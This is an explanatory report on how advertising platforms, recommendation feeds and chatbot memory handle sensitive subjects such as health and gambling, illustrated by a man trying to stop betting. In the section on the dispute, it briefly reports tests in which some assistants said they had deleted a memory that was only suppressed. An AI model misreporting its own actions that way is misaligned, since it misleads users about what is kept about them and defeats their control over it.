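# What restricted-category rules in advertising and recommenders teach chatbot personalization

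## What restricted categories are and how ads, feeds and assistants personalize

Advertising platforms, recommendation feeds and AI assistants personalize what they show each person, using records of that person's behaviour and guesses drawn from those records. Most personalization concerns everyday subjects such as shoes, holidays and football. Restricted categories are the smaller set of subjects, including health, gambling and self-harm, for which platforms limit personalization. A platform may forbid advertisers to target people by illness, leave a post about self-harm online but not recommend it to strangers, or keep a user's diagnosis out of an assistant's memory.

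Chatbots faced this problem later than ads and feeds did, because the language models behind them have no memory of their own. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the models "stateless", meaning that they keep nothing from an exchange after answering. Anything a chatbot remembers is stored in the app around the model. Companies have built a good deal of such memory since 2024. People now use chatbots as therapists and medical advisors, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, so the information they share is more intimate than a history of clicks. It is disputed whether limits designed for ads and feeds still work for this information.

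### Person, product and surroundings

Restricted-category rules may limit the use of data about a person, which products or posts can be promoted, or where they can appear. A ban on targeting people based on their depression limits the use of data. A ban on ads for unlicensed casinos limits which products can be promoted, regardless of who would see the ads. A platform that keeps beer ads away from posts about drunk driving limits where ads appear, which it can do without knowing anything about the reader.

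European privacy law regulates the data itself. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. *Special Category Data*, a summary by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, groups these into seven items. One exception is explicit consent, which a person gives for "one or more specified purposes" and which therefore doesn't cover every use.

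Article 9 does not list gambling. A diagnosis of gambling disorder would be health data, but a record of football bets is not obviously health data, and a remark such as "I bet too much" is somewhere in between. Platforms restrict gambling mainly as a product, because its legality varies by country, minors may not take part, and some adults cannot stop. The lists that companies write for assistants are different again. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a setting that users must turn on before the assistant Claude saves sensitive topics. Even then, Claude does not store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, none of which Article 9 lists.

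### How an ad reaches its viewer

Suppose a man has followed betting tipsters for two years. Last month he told his chatbot that he had lost his savings and wanted to stop betting. An ad system can show him ads without having any record of that conversation.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides the work of such a system into two phases. During ad creation, the advertiser supplies the text and image, sets a budget, and chooses who may see the ad, which is called targeting. On Facebook, an advertiser could select a predefined audience by picking attributes from the platform's menu. It could also create an advertiser-curated audience by uploading its customer list or collecting visitors to its website, and then ask Facebook for more people who resemble that group. A bookmaker might find the man by any of these routes. If the platform removes "interest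 in gambling" from its menu, the bookmaker can look for a proxy, an attribute that seems harmless but picks out nearly the same people, such as following several tipsters.

Delivery comes next, and here the platform chooses. Whenever the man's screen has room for an ad, the platform holds an auction among all the ads whose audience includes him. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to compare them:

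Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a particular user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose a bookmaker and a supermarket both target all adult men. The bookmaker bids 10 for a click and has a quality score of 0.02, while the supermarket bids 2 and has a quality score of 0.03. An average man clicks on the bookmaker's ad 0.2% of the time and on the supermarket's 2% of the time. Multiplying each bid by the click rate and adding the quality score gives totals of 0.04 and 0.07, so the supermarket wins. For the man who follows tipsters, the bookmaker's predicted click rate is 4%, which raises its total to 0.42, and it wins. The bookmaker used no sensitive attribute. Meta's machine learning made the prediction that decided the auction, and the bookmaker never saw it.

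Ali and colleagues showed that delivery alone can sort people in this way. When they ran Facebook ads with identical targeting, bodybuilding ads could reach an audience more than 80% male, and cosmetics ads one more than 90% female. They then made stereotypically male and female images over 98% transparent, so that a person saw a blank white square. Delivery still differed, which suggests that the cause was automatic classification of the images rather than viewers' reactions. The experiments measured gender and race, not gambling, and they are seven years old. But the auction in Imana and colleagues' more recent account still depends on a prediction about each user.

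Anyone checking whether a platform follows a rule on ads needs to distinguish targeting from delivery. Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to target ads by profiling people with Article 9 data. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the audits that the act requires, describes how auditors tested for this at YouTube and TikTok. YouTube's auditors relied on the fact that its menu for advertisers offers no such option. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, tested whether the moderation system blocks ads that contain forbidden keywords. The YouTube check covers targeting but not delivery. The TikTok check is even less relevant, because it examines the words of the ad, while the law concerns data about the viewer. An ad with innocuous wording could pass it and still go to people whom the system had singled out by health. Article 26(3) also covers only paid promotion, so it doesn't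 apply to unpaid suggestions from a feed or an assistant.

### How a feed ranks posts

Feeds personalize almost entirely by predicting what each user will do, with no advertiser choosing the audience. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes this process for short videos on Instagram. The system gathers videos from accounts the user follows and videos similar to those the user has recently engaged with. A lightweight model cuts these to about 100, and a filter removes any that break the rules or that Meta classes as non-recommendable. Other models then predict what the user will do with each remaining video, and the system sorts the videos by score.

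The social network X has published the form of its score:

Final score = Σ (weight × probability of action)

The actions include liking, replying, reposting and lingering over a post. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post ranks lower if someone would probably report it.

The inputs to these predictions have changed in a way that affects restricted categories. Older systems relied on features that engineers built by hand, so an engineer could find a sensitive one and remove it. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads up to 1,000 posts from a member's history, along with what the member did on seeing each one. Using this history made it possible to drop about 80% of the earlier model's features. X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its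 system.

For the man in the example, the feed holds a sequence of actions, such as watching a clip of a big win to the end and skipping a cooking video within two seconds. It may hold no entry that reads "gambling problem". A platform required to delete the sensitive attribute would then have nothing to delete, although its ranking would behave much as if the attribute were there. The negative weights don't help him much either, because they depend on his blocking or reporting the clips, and someone with a compulsion tends to keep watching.

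A rule about posts is easier to apply. Under recommendation eligibility rules, a betting clip can stay on the platform but isn't recommended to people who did not seek it. This protects the man without requiring a record of his problem. It also stops the platform from recommending the clip to people who would have enjoyed it harmlessly, and it misses football highlights with betting odds in the corner of the screen unless the classifier catches them.

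### How an assistant remembers

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights non-profit, published an early survey of how assistants personalize, *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025). It describes several methods, from account settings to retraining the model. To give an assistant memory, the app usually stores information outside the model and inserts some of it as text into the prompt, which the model reads along with the user's question.

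The simplest way assistants personalize is by saving notes about the user. ChatGPT's saved memories date from April 2024 and, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In 2025, *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, reported that these notes were stored with timestamps in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation. Anthropic says Claude saves notes on individual topics as the user chats, whether or not the user asks it to.

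An assistant may also retrieve past chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says users can ask Claude to search their earlier conversations. Sampson and Bogen explain that such systems often compare meanings rather than keywords, by turning stored passages into strings of numbers and looking for those closest to the new question. A question about overdue rent could therefore bring back a conversation about betting even if the two shared no words.

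A chatbot can build a profile of a user without being asked to remember anything and without running a search. OpenAI's "dreaming", introduced in 2025 and rebuilt in 2026, is a background process that goes through many conversations and composes an up-to-date picture of the user. The user can read and correct a summary of that picture. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave things out and that memory can include sensitive information the user has shared.

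So one confession by the man may be stored in a note, an old chat and a profile. On ChatGPT, deleting the chat does not necessarily delete a note made from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references but leaves the source in place.

### Four points of control

A rule can apply when a system infers a fact about a user, stores it, uses it to choose content, or places an ad beside a conversation. How useful a rule is at each point depends on the system.

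In ads and feeds, most of the danger comes from inference, because the man never told either system about his gambling. A platform could refuse to build a "likely gambler" segment, though the auction and the ranking model may reproduce one from his clicks. A rule against such inferences achieves much less in an assistant. It might stop the assistant from guessing at a gambling problem from late-night questions about loans, but the man has already told the assistant that he has one.

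A storage rule, such as Anthropic's setting, gives firmer protection because an app cannot misuse a note it never made. But the man then has to explain his gambling problem again. If he asks for a cheap weekend away, an assistant with no record of the problem might suggest a casino hotel because the rooms are inexpensive.

A use limit allows a system to keep a fact but restricts what it can be used for. Sampson and Bogen give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a health condition to get answers about symptoms, but doesn't want it to affect advertising or answers on unrelated subjects. For the man, the assistant could use his history to avoid the casino hotel, but would leave it out of a cover letter. ChatGPT already makes one such distinction, between personalization and safety. Turning memory off stops personalization, but OpenAI still allows limited safety uses of context in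 rare, high-risk situations.

The last point is a placement rule, such as the component in X's published code that takes nearby sensitive content into account when positioning ads in the feed. An assistant could likewise show no ads while the man is talking about his debts, but the rule would apply only during that discussion. If he asks about trains to a football match the next day, the conversation contains nothing sensitive, and a betting ad may appear unless another rule prevents it.

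Memory also weakens the placement rule. Advertisers distinguish contextual ads, which match the page or conversation on the screen, from behavioural ads, which match a person's past behaviour. Sampson and Bogen point out that a personalized assistant blurs the two, because it uses past behaviour to shape the conversation. For example, the man might ask what to do on Saturday, and the assistant might recommend a hike to keep his mind off betting. An ad system that processes only the current conversation would then receive a mention of betting that came from memory.

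### The dispute

In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen describes how companies promoted feeds and targeted ads as "relevant" and "helpful", and how these led to manipulation and discrimination. Bogen directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, formerly worked on AI policy at Meta and was one of Ali's co-authors. She expects the same commercial pressure on assistants. One source is ad sales. Another is that language models are fairly interchangeable, so a company can use a user's accumulated history to give them a reason to stay. This second pressure applies to subscription products too.

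Her second argument is that an assistant may mix contexts that people used to keep apart. If one assistant drafts a person's work emails, interprets their blood tests and helps with their budget, she asks what would stop it from using all of that when they want career advice, or when it negotiates with a life insurer for them. She doubts that users can prevent this themselves. In her team's tests, some systems reported deleting a memory that further questioning showed was only suppressed. The essay does not include transcripts, and a reader reported being unable to reproduce this finding on ChatGPT, so the result is better evidence that the controls were erratic at the time than that they had a general defect.

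However, Bogen acknowledges in her own work that an assistant differs from a feed. The man never chose to reveal his problem to the ad auction, but he told the assistant on purpose because he wanted help that depended on that information. A rule that erased his statement as if it were a suspicious inference would keep him from getting that help. Bogen also admits that her life would be easier if AI models had access to her past work, calendars and texts.

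This is a strong argument against banning storage outright, but a much weaker one against limiting use, since a man who asks for help to stop gambling has not asked for betting ads. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether use limits can work in practice. An advertising platform can remove an option from its targeting menu, but an assistant takes in free text, and Sampson and Bogen judge that methods for detecting sensitive material in that text, and for keeping it out of the wrong answers, are underdeveloped. Compliance is also harder to check. Bogen observes that safety tests usually examine a model in isolation, whereas the risks of personalization arise from the model together with what it has stored about someone. A test on a new account, for example, would miss how an assistant uses a stored record of someone's gambling debts.

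## The written rules of advertising platforms

Google and Meta have nearly opposite rules for advertisers who want to reach people with diabetes or people who bet. Google stops these advertisers from using their own lists of people but lets them choose from audiences that Google has built. Meta deletes sensitive entries from its menu of audiences but, for the most part, still accepts advertisers' own lists.

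### Google's rule, step by step

When a clinic advertises counselling for gambling addiction, Google checks whether the ad, or the website or app behind it, falls into a "sensitive interest category". PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing, lists 21 of these, including health, gambling, alcohol, religious beliefs, "relationship hardships" and negative financial status. The health category is broad. Google's examples in *Health in personalized advertising* include counselling for addiction, breathing machines for sleep apnea, and advice for parents on supporting an autistic child, where the condition is not the reader's own. Google's *Update to the Personalized advertising policy (May 2025)* (2025) clarified that the category excludes material for health professionals.

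The clinic's ad is therefore sensitive, and Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising* bars it from using advertiser-curated audiences. The clinic cannot upload its patients' email addresses through Customer Match, show the ad to people who visited its website earlier (remarketing), or ask Google to find people who resemble either group. It can still use predefined audiences, such as people with a lasting interest in a subject ("affinity") and people who seem ready to buy something ("in-market").

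Google justifies the split by saying that an advertiser's own list "may inadvertently contain sensitive user signals", whereas Google builds its predefined audiences without them. The first claim is easy to accept, because everyone on the clinic's list of past visitors has looked at a page about addiction treatment, so being on the list is itself sensitive information. The second claim has to be taken on trust, because the policy does not explain how Google removes the signals or how an outsider could check.

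A separate rule covers how anyone using Google's ad code may build an audience, whatever the ad sells. Google's *Personalized advertising* forbids audience lists based on activity on gambling sites or on sensitive facts, known or inferred, such as a high debt load or a criminal record. A shoe shop that obtained a list of heavy gamblers would break this rule, even though its ad contains nothing sensitive. This rule is probably harder to enforce than the other rule, since Google can look at an ad but usually cannot see how a shop got its customer list.

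An advertiser whose ad Google has flagged can remove the barred audiences, change the ad or the site, or appeal. Google may suspend the account after repeated violations. Search Engine Land's *How to run Google Ads in sensitive categories without remarketing*, a practitioner's guide, gives the example of a spa that sells haircuts and Botox. Because Botox is a medical procedure, the whole business could lose remarketing if the site includes it. The guide recommends moving Botox to a separate domain and a separate ad account. This is consistent with Google's rule, which classifies sites and ads, even though the spa's customers stay the same.

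### Default audiences and what stays open

On 3 June 2026 Google added a note about Demand Gen, a type of campaign that shows image and video ads on YouTube, Gmail and Google's Discover feed. These campaigns, and the older Discovery campaigns, use advertiser-curated audiences by default, so Google may not show them if they promote something sensitive. PPC Land reports that Google presented the note as a clarification and changed no rule, but points out that a health advertiser's campaign might not run if the advertiser accepts the default settings. Two months earlier, Search Engine Land had recommended Demand Gen to advertisers in restricted categories. Anyone following that advice now has to replace the default audiences first.

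Custom segments, which let an advertiser describe an audience by entering search terms or kinds of website, have caused similar confusion. The practitioner's guide lists them as forbidden for sensitive ads, while Google lists them as permitted, with a footnote. It says a sensitive ad with a custom segment can run only in Display campaigns, which place ads on other companies' websites, and there only to "non-sensitive audiences" or by matching the ad to the page. Google began allowing this in December 2025. Search Engine Land's *Google expands custom segments for restricted Display Campaigns* quoted a freelancer who asked whether health advertisers would now get back audiences they had long been denied, and why Google was not explaining what would change.

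The clinic can still use much of Google's ad system. According to the practitioner, it can bid on search keywords, choose the pages its ads appear on, and track conversions by telling Google which people went on to book an appointment. It can also use optimized targeting, in which Google's software looks for more people likely to book, based on those who booked before.

Optimized targeting is hard to tell apart from the lookalike audiences that Google bars. In both cases Google starts from the clinic's patients and finds people like them. The main difference is that the clinic never uploads or names a group when it uses optimized targeting. That keeps a sensitive list out of the clinic's targeting settings, but someone with a gambling problem may still see the ad because Google's software classed them as similar to the clinic's patients. Google may also strip sensitive signals from these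 predictions, though it promises this in its policy only for predefined audiences. Google can limit what its software uses. According to the same guide, its automated bidding ignores age, gender, parental status and ZIP code for housing, job and credit ads in the United States.

### Meta's deletions

Meta's method grew out of a discrimination scandal. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could use ethnicity to exclude people from housing ads on Facebook. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) lists the changes that followed, and the main ones appear below. "Opportunity ads" are ads for housing, jobs and credit, and "multicultural affinity" groups were audiences such as "African-American Affinity".

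| Date | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Set out to reject opportunity ads that used multicultural affinity groups |
| November 2017 | Reviewed how advertisers used such groups, and other sensitive ones, to exclude people |
| April 2018 | Removed thousands of categories from the exclusion menu |
| August 2018 | Removed 5,000 targeting options, including ways to exclude people by ethnicity or religion |
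| March 2019 | Settled with civil rights groups and agreed to remove age, gender and ethnic affinity from the targeting of opportunity ads |
| August 2020 | Removed multicultural affinity groups |
| January 2022 | Removed options relating to health, race, politics, religion and sexual orientation |
| March 2024 | Removed further options on sensitive topics such as health and race |

The early steps concerned exclusion and a few kinds of ad, but by 2022 Meta was deleting targeting options for every advertiser. *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021) gave "Chemotherapy", "Jewish holidays" and "same-sex marriage" as examples of options to be removed. Most existing campaigns could keep using the old options until 17 March 2022. Social Media Today reported a similar schedule for the 2024 removals, with notice in January and a cut-off on 18 March.

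These options had been dangerous as well as intrusive. Ng, in *Algorithmic Advertising as a Wicked Problem*, cites research finding that in November 2020 Facebook had attached the ad preference "homosexuality" to 250,000 users in Saudi Arabia, where same-sex activity can carry the death penalty. Deleting the option stops advertisers from selecting those people by that label, but does not in itself delete the data Facebook holds. Ng notes that in 2023 the company was still collecting sexual orientation from people who declared it on Facebook Dating.

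Deletion also leaves outsiders unable to tell exactly which options were removed. Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that Facebook never published a full list, and The Markup complained in *Facebook Says It’s Dropped “Sensitive” Ad Targeting Categories* (2022) that Facebook had not made clear how it assigned such interests to people. Facebook still offered more than 50,000 interests when Sapiezynski's team did its research, and some of them worked as proxies for race and politics. Advertisers could also still upload customer lists and request lookalike audiences.

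Since then the menu of interests has lost importance. In 2025 Meta merged many interests into broader groups, and under its *Version 24.0*, a notice to developers, older campaigns using the retired interests would stop by 15 January 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* reports that Meta also removed the option to exclude people by interest, having found that the median cost per conversion improved by 22.6% without it. The remaining interests are often only suggestions. Marketing consultant Jon Loomer's *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)* explains that since the end of 2021, advertisers whose campaigns aim for the most conversions have been unable to stop Meta from showing ads outside the chosen interests. Removing an interest such as "Chemotherapy" matters less if Meta's software can find cancer patients without it.

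A newer Meta rule deals with this problem more directly, by limiting what the software learns. In December 2024, Marketing Brew's *Meta plans crackdown on health related user data* described planned limits on the data that health and wellness businesses send to Meta. Search Engine Land's *How to prevent Meta Ads restrictions on health and wellness campaigns* describes three levels of restriction. At the lowest, a business can no longer send Meta certain details, such as parts of web addresses, that might name the condition a visitor was reading about. At a higher level, it cannot ask Meta to look for people likely to take steps such as adding a product to a cart. Google lets advertisers in sensitive categories use this kind of feedback. A consultant with a client in women's supplements told Marketing Brew that being unable to optimize for purchases would be "catastrophic". If losing the feedback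 would do that much harm, ad targeting probably depends more on it than on menus of interests.

### Gambling

Before a company can choose an audience for gambling ads on Google, it needs Google's certification, and it may advertise only in countries that Google has approved for that kind of gambling. For social casino games, which imitate slot machines or roulette without paying out money, Google named about 40 countries in 2025 and warned that it would suspend accounts as soon as it found them breaking the rules. Gambling ads must also carry information about responsible gambling and never target minors, as PPC Land's *Google expands offline gambling ad restrictions across 35 countries* explains.

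The checks depend on how the advertiser buys ad space. Authorized Buyers is Google's channel for companies that buy ad space through automated auctions. Google's *Gambling and games policy* for that channel used to require certification. PPC Land's *Google drops certification for gambling ads in 37 markets on Authorized* (2026) reported that Google would drop the requirement for Authorized Buyers from 10 August 2026 but keep it for ads bought through Google Ads.

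Certification allows a company to advertise but not to personalize. Google's *Update to the Personalized ads policy (March 2025)* (2025) classes online and offline gambling as sensitive, along with online casino games "regardless of whether money is exchanged". It keeps an exception for social casino app campaigns that Google's *Update to the Personalized ads policy (November 2024)* (2024) introduced. Fantasy sports and rummy apps in India had a similar exception until Google's *Update to the Personalized ads policy (February 2026)* (2026) withdrew it because of changes in Indian law. So a bookmaker cannot target personalized ads at the man who wants to stop betting, but a slot-machine app can. No money changes hands on the app's spins, but that may not be much help to someone trying to break the habit.

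Age limits are simpler because they don't depend on what an ad is about. Google shows no personalized ads to users under 18, even from predefined audiences. While it is estimating someone's age, it also holds back ads for gambling, alcohol and adult content, according to Adegbola's *Google renames age estimation ads policy as global age assurance expands*. The British betting industry added a margin for error. PoliticsHome's *Standards body the Betting and Gaming Council unveils tough new measures*, an article supplied by the industry, describes a code under which members aim their social media ads at people aged 25 and over, unless the platform can prove that it targets over-18s precisely.

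Adults can ask platforms for fewer gambling ads. The Cyprus Gaming & Casino Supervision Commission's *How to Limit Gambling Advertisements Online* (2026) explains the settings on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and warns that they usually can't remove all gambling ads. YouTube's setting, which offers "fewer" gambling ads, works only if users first turn personalized ads on, according to *How To Limit Gambling Ads On Social Media 2026* (2026) by Gamban, which makes gambling-blocking software. YouTube therefore has to keep personalizing a user's ads to honour the request. The same guide says Snapchat has no setting for gambling.

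### Lists that keep people out

A bookmaker may also want a list of people not to advertise to. In Britain, people who want to stop gambling can bar themselves from licensed online operators through a national scheme called GamStop. The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, expects operators to report each time they send marketing to a self-excluded customer. An obvious precaution would be to upload a list of those customers to an ad platform and instruct it not to show them the bookmaker's ads.

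Facebook lets gambling operators exclude vulnerable customers from the audience for their ads. The Gambling Commission's *Facebook operator guide* explains that an operator can upload these customers' identifiers, which software scrambles before sending, and exclude everyone Facebook can match. The guide also advises operators to name their lists clearly so that nobody confuses an exclusion list with an inclusion list, which would send betting ads to people who had asked not to gamble.

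Google's written rule appears to forbid exclusion lists, even those that protect people. Google describes personalization as "either including or excluding" groups of people, bars anyone promoting gambling from using Customer Match, and makes no exception for protective lists. Its 2024 Customer Match policy also applies the sensitive-category limits to customer lists. Google may still tolerate exclusion lists in practice.

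One reason for a strict rule is that landlords could use exclusion to keep ethnic groups from seeing their ads. Another is that a list of self-excluded gamblers is a list of people with gambling problems, which Google might reasonably prefer not to hold. But without exclusion, the bookmaker cannot tell Google to avoid people whom the bookmaker has a duty not to market to. In 2023 the industry's Betting and Gaming Council asked the British government to press social media platforms to join a "marketing suppression scheme" for people registered with GamStop. The council said 300,000 people would benefit, as PoliticsHome (2023) reported in another piece from the industry's side. Even a complete scheme would bind only companies that take part, and RPC's *UK Gambling Commission warns social media platforms over illegal gambling ads* (2026) notes that unlicensed operators still advertise to self-excluded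 people on social media.

### A statistical test for sensitive groups

Google tried to measure sensitivity instead of reading ads or deleting labels. In 2020 it proposed Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC) to replace the cookies that let advertisers follow individuals from site to site. Chrome would put each user in a cohort with thousands of people who had visited similar websites that week, and advertisers would see only the cohort's number.

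A group could still give its members away. If everyone in group 4,127 had visited a site about the same rare disease, the number would amount to a diagnosis. Google therefore checked every group with a version of a test called t-closeness, which measures how far a group departs from the whole population. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, set out the calculation. For each sensitive category, Google took

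Gap = share of visits in the group − share of visits in the whole population

and blocked the group if its largest gap exceeded a threshold, t. The sensitive categories were the ones in Google's personalized-ads policy.

Suppose 5% of all users visit sites about a sensitive subject, but 18% of one group does. The gap of 13 percentage points exceeds the threshold t, which Google set at 0.1, or 10 points. Google would therefore block this group, and advertisers who asked for the number would receive nothing. The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering*, the documentation for the 2021 trial, confirms the threshold and reports that 792 of 33,872 groups, about 2.3%, failed the test.

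Because the test measures a difference in percentage points, it can miss large relative differences on rare subjects. If 0.2% of all users visit sites about an uncommon illness and 8% of a group does, members of that group are 40 times as likely as the average user to visit them. The gap is only 7.8 points, below the 10-point threshold, so the group passes. A lower threshold would block this group but also more harmless ones, making the system less useful to advertisers. Google chose its threshold after using the browsing histories that some Chrome users sync with their accounts to estimate how many groups each option would remove.

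The test also required sensitive data. The digital rights group EFF observed that to check whether the groups revealed anything, Google had to collect records of which sites each group's members visited. An advertiser or regulator without those records could not have repeated the check.

Berke and Calacci ran an outside test using a year of browsing records from more than 90,000 American devices. They rebuilt the groups and applied Google's method to race and household income, which Google had not reported on. People of different races and incomes visited noticeably different websites, but the groups did not sort them by race or income any more than chance would. They caution that the method may miss some ways that groups reveal such facts.

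Their other result was much worse for FLoC. A user's group could change from week to week, and a tracker could record the sequence and use it to identify the user. After three weeks, more than half of the sequences belonged to a single device, and after four weeks 95% did, even though every weekly group had at least 2,000 members.

Google cancelled FLoC in early 2022 and proposed Topics, in which the browser would tell advertisers a user's interests, chosen from a list that left out subjects Google considered sensitive. Brave objected in *Google's Topics API* that Google should not decide what is sensitive for users, few of whom would ever change the default settings. Brave makes a rival browser, but its objection has merit. A list can leave out illness and religion and still include a subject such as parenting, which is harmless to most people but painful to someone who has just lost a child.

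### The Digital Services Act

The companies wrote all of these rules themselves and can change them when they like, as Google has done with gambling apps. The EU's Digital Services Act sets two limits that they cannot change. Article 26(3) bans ads based on profiling with data covered by Article 9 of the GDPR. Article 28(2) bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with any of a user's personal data when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Both articles use the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their health, interests or behaviour.

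Article 26(3) applies according to the data used to target an ad, while Google's main rule applies according to what the ad promotes. A clinic that advertises addiction counselling to every adult in Lyon complies with the article because it has profiled nobody. A shoe shop does not comply if its ads reach people because a system has inferred that they are depressed, even though shoes are not a sensitive product. Unlike Article 9, Article 26(3) makes no exception for users who consent.

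Article 9 leaves out gambling, so a platform that has inferred only that the man likes to bet may well be free to use that inference to show him betting ads. If he were 16, Article 28(2) would forbid this, because the ban for minors covers all personal data. But Article 28 doesn't require platforms to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, so a platform that honestly doesn't know a user's age may not be in breach.

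### Without an advertiser or a menu

Some assistants now carry ads, and OpenAI has a policy for them, so part of the advertising platforms' rules can apply to chatbots almost unchanged. The rules don't carry over as easily to an assistant's own answers. Suppose a man asks where to take his brother for dinner, and the assistant suggests a restaurant inside a casino because it remembers that he likes football, late nights and a bit of risk. The suggestion isn't an ad, since nobody paid for it.

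Google's rule on curated audiences doesn't apply here, because there is no ad to review and no advertiser's list to refuse. Certification doesn't apply either, because no company applied to promote the casino. Meta's method could work without an outside advertiser, but it needs a menu of attributes to delete from, and free text doesn't have one. Articles 26(3) and 28(2) cover only ads. They also bind only "online platforms", which the act defines as services that store information and spread it to the public at a user's request, and a private conversation does not obviously fit that description.

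The FLoC test can also be applied without an advertiser. A company could check whether its assistant suggests casinos more often to people whose stored notes mention gambling debts than to everyone else. It would still need a fixed list of sensitive subjects and a way to find them in free text. FLoC's failure over time is a warning for any system with a memory, because remarks that reveal little individually may reveal a problem when an assistant combines a month of them.

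Rules about the person or the source of the data carry over best. A company could refuse to personalize for anyone under 18, as Google does with ads, or forbid its assistant to base suggestions on what a user has said about gambling, much as Google forbids audience lists built from visits to betting sites. Taken literally, the second rule would also stop the assistant from using the man's history to steer him away from the casino. Google's apparent ban on exclusion lists creates the same problem for a bookmaker that wants to avoid showing ads to its self-excluded customers.

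## The written rules of recommendation feeds

Companies that run feeds, like those that run assistants, choose what to show people without an advertiser's request. The feed companies' written rules therefore mainly cover which posts a platform may recommend, how many similar posts it may show the same person, and what appears when someone searches for a dangerous subject.

### Allowed but not recommended

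Recommendation eligibility rules cover posts that a platform allows but should not push to strangers, such as some sincere posts about self-harm. People who follow or visit the account can still see them. Meta's *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020) made the criteria for Facebook and Instagram public, after the company consulted 50 outside experts. Instagram says it holds recommended posts to a higher standard because they come from accounts the viewer hasn't chosen to follow.

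TikTok's rules are more detailed. Its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with California's attorney general, reproduces the guidelines that took effect in September 2025. For each subject, the guidelines list which posts TikTok removes, which it keeps out of the For You feed (its main stream of recommended videos), and which it allows without that limit.

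| Subject | Removed | Kept but not recommended | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Promotion, instructions, plans, highly detailed descriptions | Less detailed descriptions; documentaries and fiction with non-graphic images | Stories of recovery that mention no method; advice on finding help |
| Eating disorders | Starvation diets; trends that compare bodies | Restrictive diets; accounts of a continuing eating disorder | Sports nutrition; religious fasting |
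| Health claims | False claims that could do serious harm, such as promoting a potentially fatal treatment | False claims about minor illnesses, such as colds | Personal medical experiences without harmful falsehoods |
| Gambling | Most marketing; minors gambling; in some regions, any promotion of gambling | In some regions, showing or promoting gambling | In some regions, marketing by approved businesses |

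TikTok also restricts the posts in the "kept but not recommended" column to adults, except the health claims. Some of these clauses may have changed since, because *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks revisions to the text, recorded TikTok's notice that a new version would apply from 24 September 2026.

A post falls into the tier because of how it might affect a stranger, even if the person who made it has done nothing wrong. A woman who films herself talking about her bulimia has broken no rule, but TikTok will not recommend the video while she is still ill, and might not let her earn money from it. TikTok can recommend a video in which she talks about surviving a suicidal period, as long as she mentions no method. The distinction is defensible, but it means people who are still ill reach fewer viewers than people who have recovered.

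Instagram is broader on self-harm. Posts that discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or that trivialise death or depression, may be ineligible for recommendation, with an exception for support and recovery. Instagram also avoids recommending "miracle cures", cosmetic procedures and supplements sold for weight loss. It does not name gambling, so a betting clip might well be eligible, although its examples of regulated products (tobacco, adult products and drugs) are only illustrative. TikTok (2024) kept every video that showed or glamorized gambling away from minors and out of recommendations. The later text sets different rules for different regions but does not name the regions, so readers cannot tell which rule applies where they live.

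Both companies apply the rule to accounts as well as posts. Instagram tries not to recommend accounts that repeatedly share ineligible posts, and treats everything from such an account as ineligible. TikTok may do the same, and may also make the account harder to find.

Eligibility is fairly easy to enforce because a platform can decide it before anyone has watched the video, and one decision covers every viewer. TikTok's software examines the words, images and sound of each upload, refers uncertain cases to moderators, and sends videos back for another review if they become popular. Creators can see in TikTok's analytics tool when a video is ineligible, and can appeal. Viewers can't check these decisions because they don't know what the feed has left out, and outsiders have to use test accounts to find out whether ineligible videos get through.

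### Limits on repetition

A video of someone crying after a breakup is harmless to most people, but forty in an evening may be harmful, especially to a teenager who is already depressed. In one British case, the 2022 inquest into the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell examined how much material about depression and self-harm she had seen.

YouTube announced in November 2023 that it would limit repeated recommendations to teenagers of videos that idealise certain bodies, weights or fitness levels, or that show intimidation. It chose these subjects because a single video may be innocuous but a long run of them may not be. TikTok's guidelines contain a similar clause covering extreme fitness or dieting, sexual suggestiveness, sadness and "overgeneralized mental health advice". The clause is weak because TikTok says only that it aims to prevent such repetition and gives no number for judging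 whether it has failed.

A classifier that judges one video at a time cannot enforce a limit of this kind. Suppose a platform allows at most 10 sad videos among the last 50 it has shown someone:

Show another sad video only if (sad videos among the last 50) < 10

Under a repetition limit, the platform may show a breakup video to Amira, who has seen 3 similar videos, but not to Ben, who has seen 10. A classifier that receives only the video must give the same answer for both, however accurate it is. A stricter classifier would protect Ben only by withholding the video from Amira and everyone else, which would turn the repetition limit into an eligibility rule.

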